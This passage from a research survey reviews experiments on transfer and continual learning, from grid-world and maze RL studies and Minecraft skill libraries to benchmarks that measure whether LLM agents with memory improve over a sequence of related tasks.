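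Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time to measure the effect of each. Both groups gave each new task a fresh output layer, emptied the store of recent experience and began with random actions, so those choices cannot explain the disagreement. The comparison does show that transfer depends on the learner as well as the pair of tasks, so learning to hammer may help one learner close a tap and hinder another.

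### Banyan: many tasks instead of ten

Continual World has only ten different tasks, so it cannot show what happens when an agent learns from thousands. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world called Banyan to study this in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. The agent has to make a goal object by following a recipe it cannot see. It walks around, picks up objects, transforms some of them and puts others side by side to combine them. It can see the whole grid and a description of the goal object.

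Producing the goal earns a reward of 1. Combining two objects that the recipe needs for something else earns −1 and ends the episode. The rules for what each combination produces never change, so the agent can carry that knowledge from one task to another. Banyan can vary three things separately:

- The layout is the arrangement of walls and objects, so a new layout changes the route but not the recipe.
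- The object assignment determines which objects fill the places in a recipe. The steps keep the same structure but involve different things.
- The topology is the structure of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which others. A new topology requires a new plan.

Recipes are one to six levels deep, and every shorter recipe is part of a longer one, so the agent has easier tasks to start on.

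#### One change of tasks

In the first set of experiments, the agent trained on one collection of tasks and then moved to a new collection that differed in one of these three ways. Seth and colleagues measured the transfer gap, which is the success rate at the start of the new collection minus the success rate at the end of the old one. The transfer gap compares the agent with its own earlier performance, whereas forward transfer in Continual World compares it with an agent that starts from scratch. A gap of zero means that performance didn't drop when the tasks changed, but the gap doesn't measure how fast the agent learns afterwards.

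Greater diversity in the first collection brought the gap closer to zero for all three kinds of change. This happened with both PPO, which trains a policy directly, and PQN, which learns the value of each action. PQN's value estimates were also more accurate on the new tasks when its earlier training had been more diverse.

Training on the second collection also did much less harm to performance on the first when the first contained many topologies. Variety in layouts or objects made no visible difference. Seth and colleagues point out that an agent can use the same order of steps in a new layout or with new objects, but each topology needs its own order, so learning many topologies requires broader knowledge.

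The main result also held in a world where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them. When the tasks changed, the success rate dropped by about 0.95 if the first collection had one object assignment, and by about 0.5 if it had 1,000.

#### Nine changes of tasks

The second set of experiments used ten collections in sequence, each with n layouts and n topologies. When n is 256, this gives up to 65,536 combinations of the longest recipes. If diversity simply made learning more transferable, the agent with the most diverse training should have been the best by the end.

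| | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first collection, just after training on it | about 0.69 | about 0.77 |
| Success on the tenth collection, just after training on it | about 0.94 | about 0.81 |

The agent with moderate diversity started lower but kept improving. The agent with the most diversity moved smoothly from one collection to the next, but its success rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 between the third collection and the tenth. Final success fell steadily as diversity increased from the moderate setting to the highest.

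When the experimenters retested the most diverse agent on its first collection after all ten, its success had risen from 0.77 to 0.93, with no further practice on those tasks. The network could therefore do well on a collection with 65,536 combinations in the training time available, but it did better on tasks it had last practised nine collections earlier than on those it had just finished practising.

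Seth and colleagues suggest that later training kept improving the network's general knowledge of recipes but made it worse at fitting the details of each new collection. They compare this to primacy bias, in which the features a network learns first shape everything it learns later. They have not tested that explanation.

Continual backpropagation, which is designed to prevent loss of plasticity, did not restore steady improvement. Neither did replay, a larger network, or replacing the original recurrent network with a transformer. Giving each collection its own output layer made success fall to about 0.1 at every change before recovering, and eliminated the gains on old tasks. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game in which the agent has to make a green object touch a blue one while keeping it away from a red one.

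These experiments tried one remedy at a time, mostly with three runs per setting, and combining remedies might work better. The networks were tiny compared with current language models, whose developers also rely on very diverse training. No one has tested whether such models would reach a similar plateau if their weights kept changing after release.

### What decides whether transfer helps or hurts

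Similarity between tasks matters more than the number of tasks. Xie and Finn tested their robot on inserting a key horizontally after different amounts of earlier training. It succeeded 48 percent of the time after one earlier task and 54 percent after three, all of them vertical insertions. After five earlier tasks, one of them horizontal, it succeeded 81 percent of the time. Two more tasks, including another horizontal one, added only 3 points. Malagón and colleagues likewise found high reference values among versions of a single game, at 0.70 for Space Invaders and 0.67 for Freeway. However, they used PPO for the games and SAC for the robot tasks, so similarity may not explain the whole difference between the two.

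Similar tasks can have conflicting goals, such as turning a valve in opposite directions. A policy trained to turn the valve one way is a poor starting point for turning it the other way, but the old data are still useful once relabelled for the new goal. If the goals are compatible, the old policy can help immediately by collecting better data than random actions would.

Even training on the same task twice does not guarantee much transfer. When the robot arm in Continual World finished a task and started it again as if it were new, transfer averaged 0.38, and for pushing a puck it was −0.01. Before the second round, the program deleted the arm's recent experience and made it act at random for 10,000 steps, so a competent policy was then trained on the results of random movements. In a version of the network with one shared output layer, keeping the old data raised the average from 0.38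 to 0.58, and skipping the random actions raised it to 0.61.

All the robot learners in these studies received a signal when a new task began, so their designers could decide in advance what to reset at that point. Meinert and colleagues count this signal as privileged information. Without it, an agent would have to detect that its surroundings or goals had changed, then determine which of its data, value estimates and learned behaviors were still worth keeping.

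## Do accumulated skills solve sparse-reward problems that are out of reach from scratch?

The robot arms in Continual World can usually learn a task from scratch, so earlier learning only saves them time. Researchers who see reuse as the main problem make the bolder claim that an agent with the right skills can solve some sparse-reward tasks that it could not solve from scratch.

### How stored skills change the odds

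Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this claim in a maze called the CT-graph. At every location the agent sees a small grey image and chooses one of three actions. One action moves it along a corridor, and the other two take the two branches of a junction. Choosing the wrong kind of action for its location ends the episode and sends the agent back to the start. The only reward is 1, for reaching one particular end of the maze.

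To reach an end behind five junctions, the agent also has to pass through six stretches of corridor, so it makes 11 choices. Only one sequence of choices leads to the reward, so an agent that acts at random finds it on average once in 3^11 = 177,147 episodes.

The right action in a corridor is the same in every maze, so an agent that has mastered shallower mazes already knows 6 of the 11 choices. If it picks at random only at the 5 junctions, it succeeds on average once in 3^5 = 243 episodes. If it has also learned that the corridor action never works at a junction, it has two options left at each and succeeds on average once in 2^5 = 32 episodes.

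Old skills usually make the right action more likely, but not certain. Even a modest improvement in each choice compounds over a long route. If reaching the reward takes 11 correct choices and the agent makes each one with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^11. That is about once in 276 episodes at p = 0.6 and about once in 12 at p = 0.8.

The same multiplication can work against an agent with a bad habit. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of taking the right action at each of ten choices, but an old habit leaves it only a 1 in 100,000 chance at the eleventh. It will succeed about once in 287,000 episodes, less often than an agent that acts at random.

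### Eight mazes of increasing depth

The experiment had eight tasks, each with a different end to find, and there were two tasks at each depth from two junctions to five. The agents were given the tasks in order of depth and had 102,400 steps for each. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues ran each method five times. The table shows how many steps, in thousands, each method took to reach 75 percent of the best possible performance.

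| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new masks in equal shares | 7 and 6 | 7 and 5 | 6 and 10 | 4 and 13 |
| Half the weight on the new mask | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 | 16, then failed | Failed both |
| Independent masks | 7 and 8 | 22 and 18 | Failed both | Failed both |
| EWC | 8 and 12 | 18 and 25 | Failed both | Failed both |
| Ordinary training of one network | 8 and 8 | 31 and 26 | Failed both | Failed both |

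The equal-shares agent learned all eight tasks. The agent that gave half the weight to its new mask only partly learned the two tasks at depth 4, though its average passed 75 percent on the first. The new mask probably made the agent's choices too random for a long route.

The independent masks are the from-scratch control because they share nothing. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also trained a separate network on each task as a reference for measuring forward transfer, and these networks did no better on the deepest mazes. On the last two tasks, agents that failed completely had a forward transfer of zero, which the formula gives only if the reference networks also earned nothing.

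Ordinary training, which keeps training the same network with no protection against forgetting, never reached the 75 percent mark beyond depth 3. But its forward transfer was 0.31 on both tasks at depth 4 and 0.14 on the first task at depth 5, so it must have found the reward in the deeper mazes in some runs.

Whether a reward is out of reach also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. A random episode in this maze lasts two or three actions on average, so 102,400 steps allow roughly 35,000 to 50,000 episodes. At depth 4, random behaviour succeeds once in 19,683 episodes, so a randomly acting agent should find the reward about twice. At depth 5, only about one run in five should find it at all. An agent that used the steps for all eight tasks on a single depth-5 maze could expect to find the reward about twice. That might be too few times to learn from, but the experiment did not include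 such an agent.

The tasks also suited the method. In every maze, the goals were the first two ends. If the designers numbered the ends from one side to the other, the two routes at each depth share every turn except the last, and the first route always turns the same way. An average of the old policies would then be nearly right from the start, which would explain why the first goal at depth 5 took only 4,000 steps, fewer than the very first task, and the second took 13,000. When the goals covered every end of a maze, the equal-shares agent had been slower than the agent that put half its weight on the new mask.

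The agent depended on a helpful task order too. If the deepest maze had come first, it would have had no masks to reuse. It was also told which task it was doing, so it never had to detect that the maze had changed. On ten robot tasks, which have less in common, both ways of combining old masks slowed learning on average, with forward transfer of −0.33 for equal shares and −0.61 for the other method.

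### Losing a skill on the way to the place that needs it

The maze agent stored its old masks separately, so it could not lose them. An agent that trains a single network may lose a skill before it can use it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) reports this in several games and robot tasks.

A task can be divided into situations close to the start and situations far from it, which the agent can reach only by getting through the close ones. A pretrained agent may already be good at the far part. But when it begins the whole task, all its new experience comes from the close part, and training on that experience changes the weights it uses for the far part. By the time it gets there, it may have to learn the skill again.

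One test used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and collects keys and treasure. Rewards are so rare that the game has long been a standard test of exploration. The experimenters first trained an agent to play from Room 7 onward, then started it in the first room, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations to help it explore. The agent took about 20 million steps to get back to Room 7, and along the way its success rate in tests of that room dropped considerably. The rate improved once the agent returned to the room but did not reach its original level.

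Behavioural cloning prevented most of this loss by keeping the agent's responses in the later rooms close to its recorded ones. This agent learned faster and scored higher than agents trained from scratch or with ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning appeared at around 20 million steps, when the agents began to enter Room 7.

In a robot test, an arm had to complete four stages in one episode: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a bolt out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. The pretrained arm could already do the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning was almost no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions in the last stage, but its success rate there had fallen to zero. A long sequence fails if the agent forgets any necessary part of it. With behavioural cloning, the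 arm completed all four stages 80 percent of the time.

In NetHack, a game with randomly generated dungeons, the pretrained policy had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level of the dungeon, whereas the program often went much deeper. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score. Wołczyk and colleagues then used a technique called kickstarting, which penalises the agent for departing from the pretrained policy in the situations it meets during training. The score rose to more than 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network.

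NetHack's score rises during play, so it is not a pure sparse-reward problem, but its box-pushing puzzles come close. Solving these puzzles, which appear in some levels, brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that is crucial later. The agent trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost its ability to solve them as it pursued quicker gains. The agent trained with behavioural cloning kept this ability by rehearsing recorded solutions. Kickstarting worked less well because the agent did not meet the puzzles early in training and so did not rehearse them.

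Kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot test because it made the agent imitate the pretrained policy in early situations where that policy performed badly. Any of these methods can also limit an agent's learning if the old policy is poor. The results show that an agent may need protection against forgetting even if its performance on the old task doesn't matter. They are weaker evidence that skills let an agent solve a task it otherwise couldn't, since the comparison with training from scratch in Montezuma's Revenge measured speed and score.

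### Running one skill for many steps

The options framework, in which an upper-level policy runs one skill at a time, is another way to shorten the search. In *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016) trained four networks in separate rooms of the game: one to get past obstacles to an exit, one to pick up a block, one to break a door and one to place a block. The upper-level policy could then choose among these four skills and six basic actions, such as moving forward or turning.

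The new task had three rooms. The agent had to cross the first, pick up a block and break the door in the second, and place the block in the third, all within 100 steps. Each step carried a small penalty, and the agent earned a positive reward only after finishing everything. Choosing at random among ten options, the controller would pick the four skills in the right order about once in 10,000 tries. Without the skills, it would have to find dozens of correct basic actions.

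Three versions of the controller succeeded in 85, 91 and 94 percent of attempts. The same kind of learner failed without the skills. It did solve the task when Tessler and colleagues gave it additional rewards, but it needed much more training. This comparison doesn't count the training that produced the four skills.

In a simpler test with two rooms, an agent trained from scratch succeeded half the time. A network trained to leave a single room succeeded 68 percent of the time with no further training, and a controller that could use that network reached 76 percent. The skill transferred even though the exit of the first room looked different from the one in training. In the three-room task, the controller used the skills less as training went on, down to about 20 percent of the time by the end, because the rooms differed slightly from those the networks were trained in.

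Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *SKILLS*, gave a simulated robot arm a series of tasks that built on one another: lifting a green block, stacking it on a yellow one, building a pyramid and finally making a tower of three blocks. The arm received a reward only when the blocks were in the right place. The solution to each task became a skill for later ones, so this experiment comes closer to accumulation than experiments with a single round of pretraining.

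A policy called the scheduler chooses which skill to run and for how long, from 10 to 100 steps. Meanwhile, the program trains a new policy for the task on all the resulting data. The new policy can improve on the old skills because it doesn't have to be a sequence of them. The old skills stay frozen, so the arm can't forget them.

The scheduler was the only method to learn consistently on all the block tasks. The others had the same skills but fine-tuned them, mixed them at each step or trained a new policy to imitate them, and most never learned to earn a reward. So the arm needed both the right skills and enough time with each one to get somewhere new. A version of the scheduler that chose again at every step failed at stacking when its skills were imperfect. Every method worked when it had a single, nearly perfect skill.

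An episode lasts 600 steps, so a scheduler that runs each skill for 100 steps makes only six decisions. With four stored skills and the new policy to choose from, there are 5^6 = 15,625 possible sequences, some of which should reach the goal. For the tower, the arm had nine useful skills, which gives 10^6, or one million, sequences. Adding four irrelevant skills raises this to about 7.5 million. In the experiment, larger sets of skills lowered performance on the tower more than on stacking or the pyramid. With only irrelevant skills, the arm learned nothing.

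Vezzani and colleagues also tried lifting and stacking with rewards that guided the arm throughout, and every method learned. In these tasks, the stored skills substituted for a well-designed reward function. But people had designed such functions for many of the basic skills, including holding the green block just above the yellow one, which is most of the way to stacking it.

### Voyager with and without its skill library

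*Voyager: An Open-Ended Embodied Agent with Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft and stores its skills as programs. It uses the language model GPT-4, whose weights never change. GPT-4 proposes a goal that suits the agent's situation and writes a program to achieve it. The agent runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it in response to any errors. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the goal has been met, the agent saves the program in a library with a short description, and later programs can call it.

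Wang and colleagues removed the library in one version. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each version needed to make its first tool of each kind, counting only successful runs. Each version had three runs of up to 160 rounds.

| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the library | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |

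The version with the skill library made a diamond tool in one of its three runs, and the version without it never did in three. This is weak evidence that the library made the task possible, because even if it had no effect, a single success among the six runs would fall in the library's group half the time.

A second test gives better evidence that the skill library makes the agent faster. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass, with three runs for each item. With the library from its earlier play, the agent succeeded in all 12 runs and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the item. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs but took 26 to 36 rounds on average.

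Voyager uses GPT-4, which was trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft, including which materials each tool requires. Voyager therefore did not have to discover these requirements by trial and error, and it did not learn from rewards. Its results are weak evidence about whether a skill library would help an agent with no prior knowledge of the game.

### When a planner has to find the reward

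In *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), He, Xu and colleagues encountered the exploration problem in BlocksWorld, where an agent rearranges six blocks into a required pattern. The agent describes the scene with relations such as "block X is on block Y", and its network learns logical rules about these relations. Most of the network's layers carry shared knowledge from one task to the next, while each task has its own output layer.

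The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each step and 100 for completing the pattern. It had up to 84 possible actions at each step, though many were invalid at any one time. Agents that trained on one task at a time found too few rewards to learn a meaningful policy.

He and colleagues solved this by collecting the data in advance. They used an optimal planning program to generate 50,000 steps of experience for each task, with a large share of random actions mixed in. Both the agent with shared knowledge and the agents that learned each task separately then trained on these records.

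On the first three tasks, shared knowledge gave no advantage. On the last two, which were harder, the agent with shared knowledge learned much faster, and some of the separate agents never found the best policy. The planner had already found the reward, so this is evidence that old rules help an agent learn from a reward once it has an example of one, but not that they help it find the reward.

### Routes that don't depend on earlier tasks

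An agent can also reach a distant reward by exploring one task more systematically. *Go-Explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and how it got to them. The program picks a promising place, returns the agent to it and explores from there. The original version returned the agent by restoring a saved state of the game. After exploring, it trained a policy on the best routes so that the agent could cope with small variations.

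Sparse rewards are hard to find because an agent must make many correct choices in a row, and the probabilities of those choices multiply. An agent that can return to known places avoids this multiplication. The five-junction maze has 63 stretches of corridor and 31 junctions. An agent that could return to any of these 94 places, and tell them apart, could try all three actions in each one in 282 attempts, which would be enough to find the reward without skills from earlier mazes.

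Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. Its archive of saved states is a kind of accumulated experience, but it comes entirely from the game the agent is trying to solve. The method is harder to apply in environments that can't be reset to a saved state. A later version learned to return to the states in its archive, which takes more training.

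Two other routes have been tested in Minecraft. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone and work up to an iron pickaxe. *Video PreTraining*, by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), began with 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers hired people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program recorded their actions. They trained a network on these recordings to infer the actions in the online videos, then trained a policy to imitate those actions.

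Reinforcement learning improved that policy until it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute episodes. The same training from random weights earned almost no reward. This is strong evidence that existing skills can determine in practice whether training succeeds, but the agent got those skills from people rather than building them up over a series of tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues point out that the training also included a penalty to limit forgetting.

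Less than a year later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), described DreamerV3, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a sequence of easier tasks. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts the results of its actions, then uses that model to generate imagined experience for training its policy. It did receive a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, and it could break blocks faster than the game usually allows. Even so, a better learning algorithm reached a goal that had seemed to require human skills.

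### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

The most recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation (2026). The agent gets no instructions or stated goal. The reward is sparse in the sense that the agent gets none until it completes a level. But after each action it sees the resulting grid of coloured squares, and an agent that reasons about what changed can work out the rules before completing a level. The scoring also penalises blind search by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed.

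When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all its games, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. ARC Prize verified these results, which Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

These games are new to the model, so it has no stored policy for any of them. It can still use what it learned in training, and what it learns in a game's first levels helps with later ones. This resembles the view that pretraining and in-context learning are enough. We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games during training, which would also be a form of skill reuse.

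These results count against the idea that an agent has to practise the parts of a problem before it can find a rare reward. The low odds of finding the reward by random exploration apply only to an agent that acts at random. A good guess about the goal makes the right action much more likely at each step, just as an old skill does.

### Who decides what to practise?

In the maze, the independent masks were trained on the same tasks in the same order as the agent that solved them all. They failed because they carried nothing over from one task to the next, so a good curriculum was not enough by itself. Having skills to reuse was not enough either, since the robot arm learned nothing when its only skills were irrelevant. The experimenters had chosen its useful skills with the final tasks in mind.

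An agent in the real world would usually have to decide for itself what to practise. Voyager did this by having GPT-4 propose its goals. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with randomly ordered goals, the agent discovered 93 percent fewer kinds of item. GPT-4 could propose sensible goals because it already had a rough knowledge of Minecraft from its training, which an agent in an unfamiliar setting would lack.

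Meinert and colleagues' list of what a continual learner should be able to do includes acquiring reusable skills before any reward makes them useful, then applying them when a reward appears. The maze agent, however, learned every skill from a reward at the end of a simpler maze, so without rewards in the shallow mazes it would have had no skills to use in the deep ones.

They also object to experiments that return the agent to a fixed starting point. Resets let the maze agent fail tens of thousands of times without lasting consequences, and they let Tessler and colleagues' agent attempt the same three rooms repeatedly. Without resets, a robot that breaks the only door in the wrong way may not get a second attempt. Skills that make success more likely on the first try would be more useful in that setting, but so would knowing which actions the robot can't undo.

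## Do AI agents that keep a record of their experience improve with it?

Wang and colleagues measured what Voyager's skill library contributed by removing it and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Many reports of agents that learn from experience lack such a comparison. An agent may do better on its fiftieth task than on its first only because the fiftieth was easier. It may also score well throughout because its language model was already strong, without having learned anything from the tasks.

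### The memory-wiped control

To rule out these explanations, experimenters need a sequence of related tasks and an agent that carries its memory from one task to the next. They also need a control run, in which the same agent faces the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this control. They measure:

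gain = (r_kept − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

Here r_kept is the agent's average reward when it keeps its memory, r_wiped is its average reward when its memory is wiped, and r_max is the highest possible reward. Continual World measures forward transfer with a formula of the same form, but its baseline is a network trained from scratch instead of a memory-wiped agent.

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table and column names. Prices are in cents for some products and in dollars for others. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.551 with its memory and 0.205 without it, so its gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.44.

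The control is informative only if the tasks require something the model did not learn in training. Otherwise, a strong model does well with an empty memory, and experience can add little. LifelongAgentBench (Zheng et al., 2025) gives agents linked tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Asawa and colleagues object that such benchmarks state what the agent is supposed to learn, rely on general abilities, or use a single unchanging environment.

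*CLIN* (2023) reported an encouraging early result with an agent that carries out simple science experiments in a text-based world and keeps lessons from its attempts. Those lessons raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new surroundings and by 13 on new tasks. Further attempts, with the memory updated after each, added another 17 points in new surroundings and 7 on new tasks.

### Continual Learning Exam: 120 tasks without a control

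*Continual Learning Exam* is the largest of the recent tests, with 120 tasks of five levels each, written by more than 50 professionals. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor core. Over the five levels, it works out which later bug fixes affect the chip, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, checks the chip's security, and lists the known faults for customers.

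An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness keeps its memories and skills across all 120 tasks. The experimenters ran the whole exam twice with each of 17 combinations of harness and model. In the first run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which category of requirements it had missed and could revise its work once. The table gives five of the 17 results, in percent.

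| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and revision | Tasks completed, with feedback and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 5.8 |

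Feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This gain does not measure accumulated experience, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt at the same piece of work even if it remembers nothing afterwards. According to the paper, measuring what agents carry between tasks would require a matched run with the harness reset before each task, and the paper reports no such run.

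The low completion rates do not show that agents failed to learn, either, because long checklists could produce them without any failure of memory. A submission passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the average task has 134 items across its five levels. An agent that never learned or forgot anything, and satisfied each item 98 percent of the time independently of the others, would pass an average first level of 19 items 68 percent of the time but complete all five levels only 7 percent of the time. The median system in the second run showed a similar drop, passing 62.5 percent of first levels and completing 8.3 percent of tasks.

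Some figures that look like evidence of learning are just as ambiguous. In the second run, the median system passed 55 percent of the second levels it reached and 80 percent of the fifth levels, but it reached the fifth level only on tasks where it had passed the first four, which were probably the tasks that suited it best. Across the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2 percent of levels and OpenClaw passed 16.8 percent, but the two harnesses differ in more than memory, and Hermes-Agent used 1.9 times as many tokens.

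A better test would compare an agent that had worked its way up to level 4 with a fresh agent that started there. The exam allows this because an agent can start at a later level with the necessary files from earlier levels supplied. The comparison would separate the effect of remembered lessons from the effect of saved files.

### What the control shows

*Continual Learning Bench* has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems. Besides the database task, they include mapping radio transmitters, fixing a codebase, estimating patients' survival, predicting furniture sales and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Asawa and colleagues compared agents that kept their entire history in the context window with agents that used several memory systems. With the notepad, the model writes notes for itself. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most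 relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code keeps one continuous conversation and compresses it as it grows.

| Model | Memory | Average gain, percent | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Entire history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18 |
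| GPT-5.4 | Entire history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14 |

All 12 systems that Asawa and colleagues tested improved on average with recorded experience, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available. They conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did as well as the full history when both used the same model.

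The effect of memory differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Memory helped every system with the transmitters, the database and the sales forecasts. It lowered the scores of seven of the 12 systems on patient survival, five at poker and four on the codebase, though several of these losses were small compared with the variation between runs. The largest loss was not small by that comparison. With a notepad, Sonnet's total reward at poker fell from 317 to 115.

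Memory is sometimes easy to benefit from, as in the transmitter task. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, and the agent has to list every occupied channel, including the silent ones, so an agent that writes down each channel when it first appears will beat one that sees only the latest scan. The survival task instead requires the agent to work out which patterns hold across different studies, and correlations within individual studies seem to have misled every system.

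*SCLATE* (2026) gives more favourable evidence from a simulated workplace. It ran ten models for 30 simulated workdays, and with every model, each memory set-up did better than the same harness without memory. However, adding a separate memory system to a harness that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The harness also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was 59.8 percent with Hermes's own memory and 46.0 percent with Claude Code's. Hermes's advantage came partly from a rule that made the agent check its work after using tools, which is not a form of memory.

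### Building tasks that can help one another

If an agent gains nothing from its memory, the memory may be bad or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, separates these explanations by controlling how the tasks relate. Its compositional streams are designed to let an agent reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks in later ones, while its naive streams don't guarantee any opportunity for reuse. The paper measures how much an agent gains from earlier experience in each kind of stream and on held-out tasks.

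One study tested memory designs for AI agents on coding, research and language reasoning. To compare the designs, it introduced MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, general insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences. Good and bad designs barely differed on naive streams, which string together unrelated tasks, but compositional streams, which are built for reuse, showed clearer differences in plasticity. On the naive streams and held-out tasks, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks may therefore understate the value of a good memory, while one built for reuse may overstate its value in ordinary work.

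*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) also builds later tasks out of earlier ones. Its agents practise basic tasks and then attempt tasks that combine three to six actions. As the number of actions grew, agents without experience failed almost every time. Agents with earlier practice kept a fairly stable advantage, whether they stored their experience as examples in the context or as skills.

### LifeMem: one memory for ten environments

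An agent that works in several environments may store experience that is useful in only one of them. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten sets of tasks, including household chores in a text-based world, online shopping, web browsing and questions about data. Its method groups past attempts by the procedure the agent followed, not by subject, and writes one general skill for each group. When a group becomes large and varied, the method splits it. For a new task, the agent receives similar attempts from the same environment, along with the skills for their groups.

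The table compares this method with three other memory methods and with an agent that has no memory. Synapse retrieves past attempts, ExpeL draws lessons from successes and failures, and AutoSkill writes skills from successes. The figures are average scores after all the training tasks.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | ExpeL | AutoSkill | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 33.2 | 44.1 |
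| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 40.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 42.0 | 43.3 | 35.8 | 46.5 |

LifeMem's backward transfer was also positive with all three models. As the memory grew, performance on earlier tasks rose by an average of 3 to 7 percent of its previous level. With AutoSkill, performance on earlier tasks fell by 6 to 9 percent, although no weights changed. Qiu and colleagues attribute such losses to irrelevant attempts from other environments, which make the extracted skills less useful.

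The averages again obscure cases where memory lowered scores. With DeepSeek, the agent scored 48.1 on web browsing without memory and between 32 and 35 with each of the four memory methods. The memories came from supplied records of about 12,500 tasks rather than the tested agents' own work, so the experiment does not quite measure whether agents improve with their own experience. GPT-4.1 produced the records for sets of tasks that had none, and it also extracted the lessons for the three comparison methods. Part of the improvement in a weaker model such as GPT-4o-mini may therefore come from seeing how a stronger model solved similar problems.

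### How memories go wrong

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, examined this damage more closely. They used one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, on four streams of tasks that changed after every block of 50, and never told the agent when a block had ended. They compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each task and retrieves the lesson whose original request is most similar to the new request. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory and the program that runs the agent.

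The table shows average changes in percentage points relative to the agent's original, empty state. Plasticity is the improvement on a type of task by the end of its own block. The next column is the sum of the harm to each type before and after its block.

| Method | Plasticity | Harm from other blocks | Net change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
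| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

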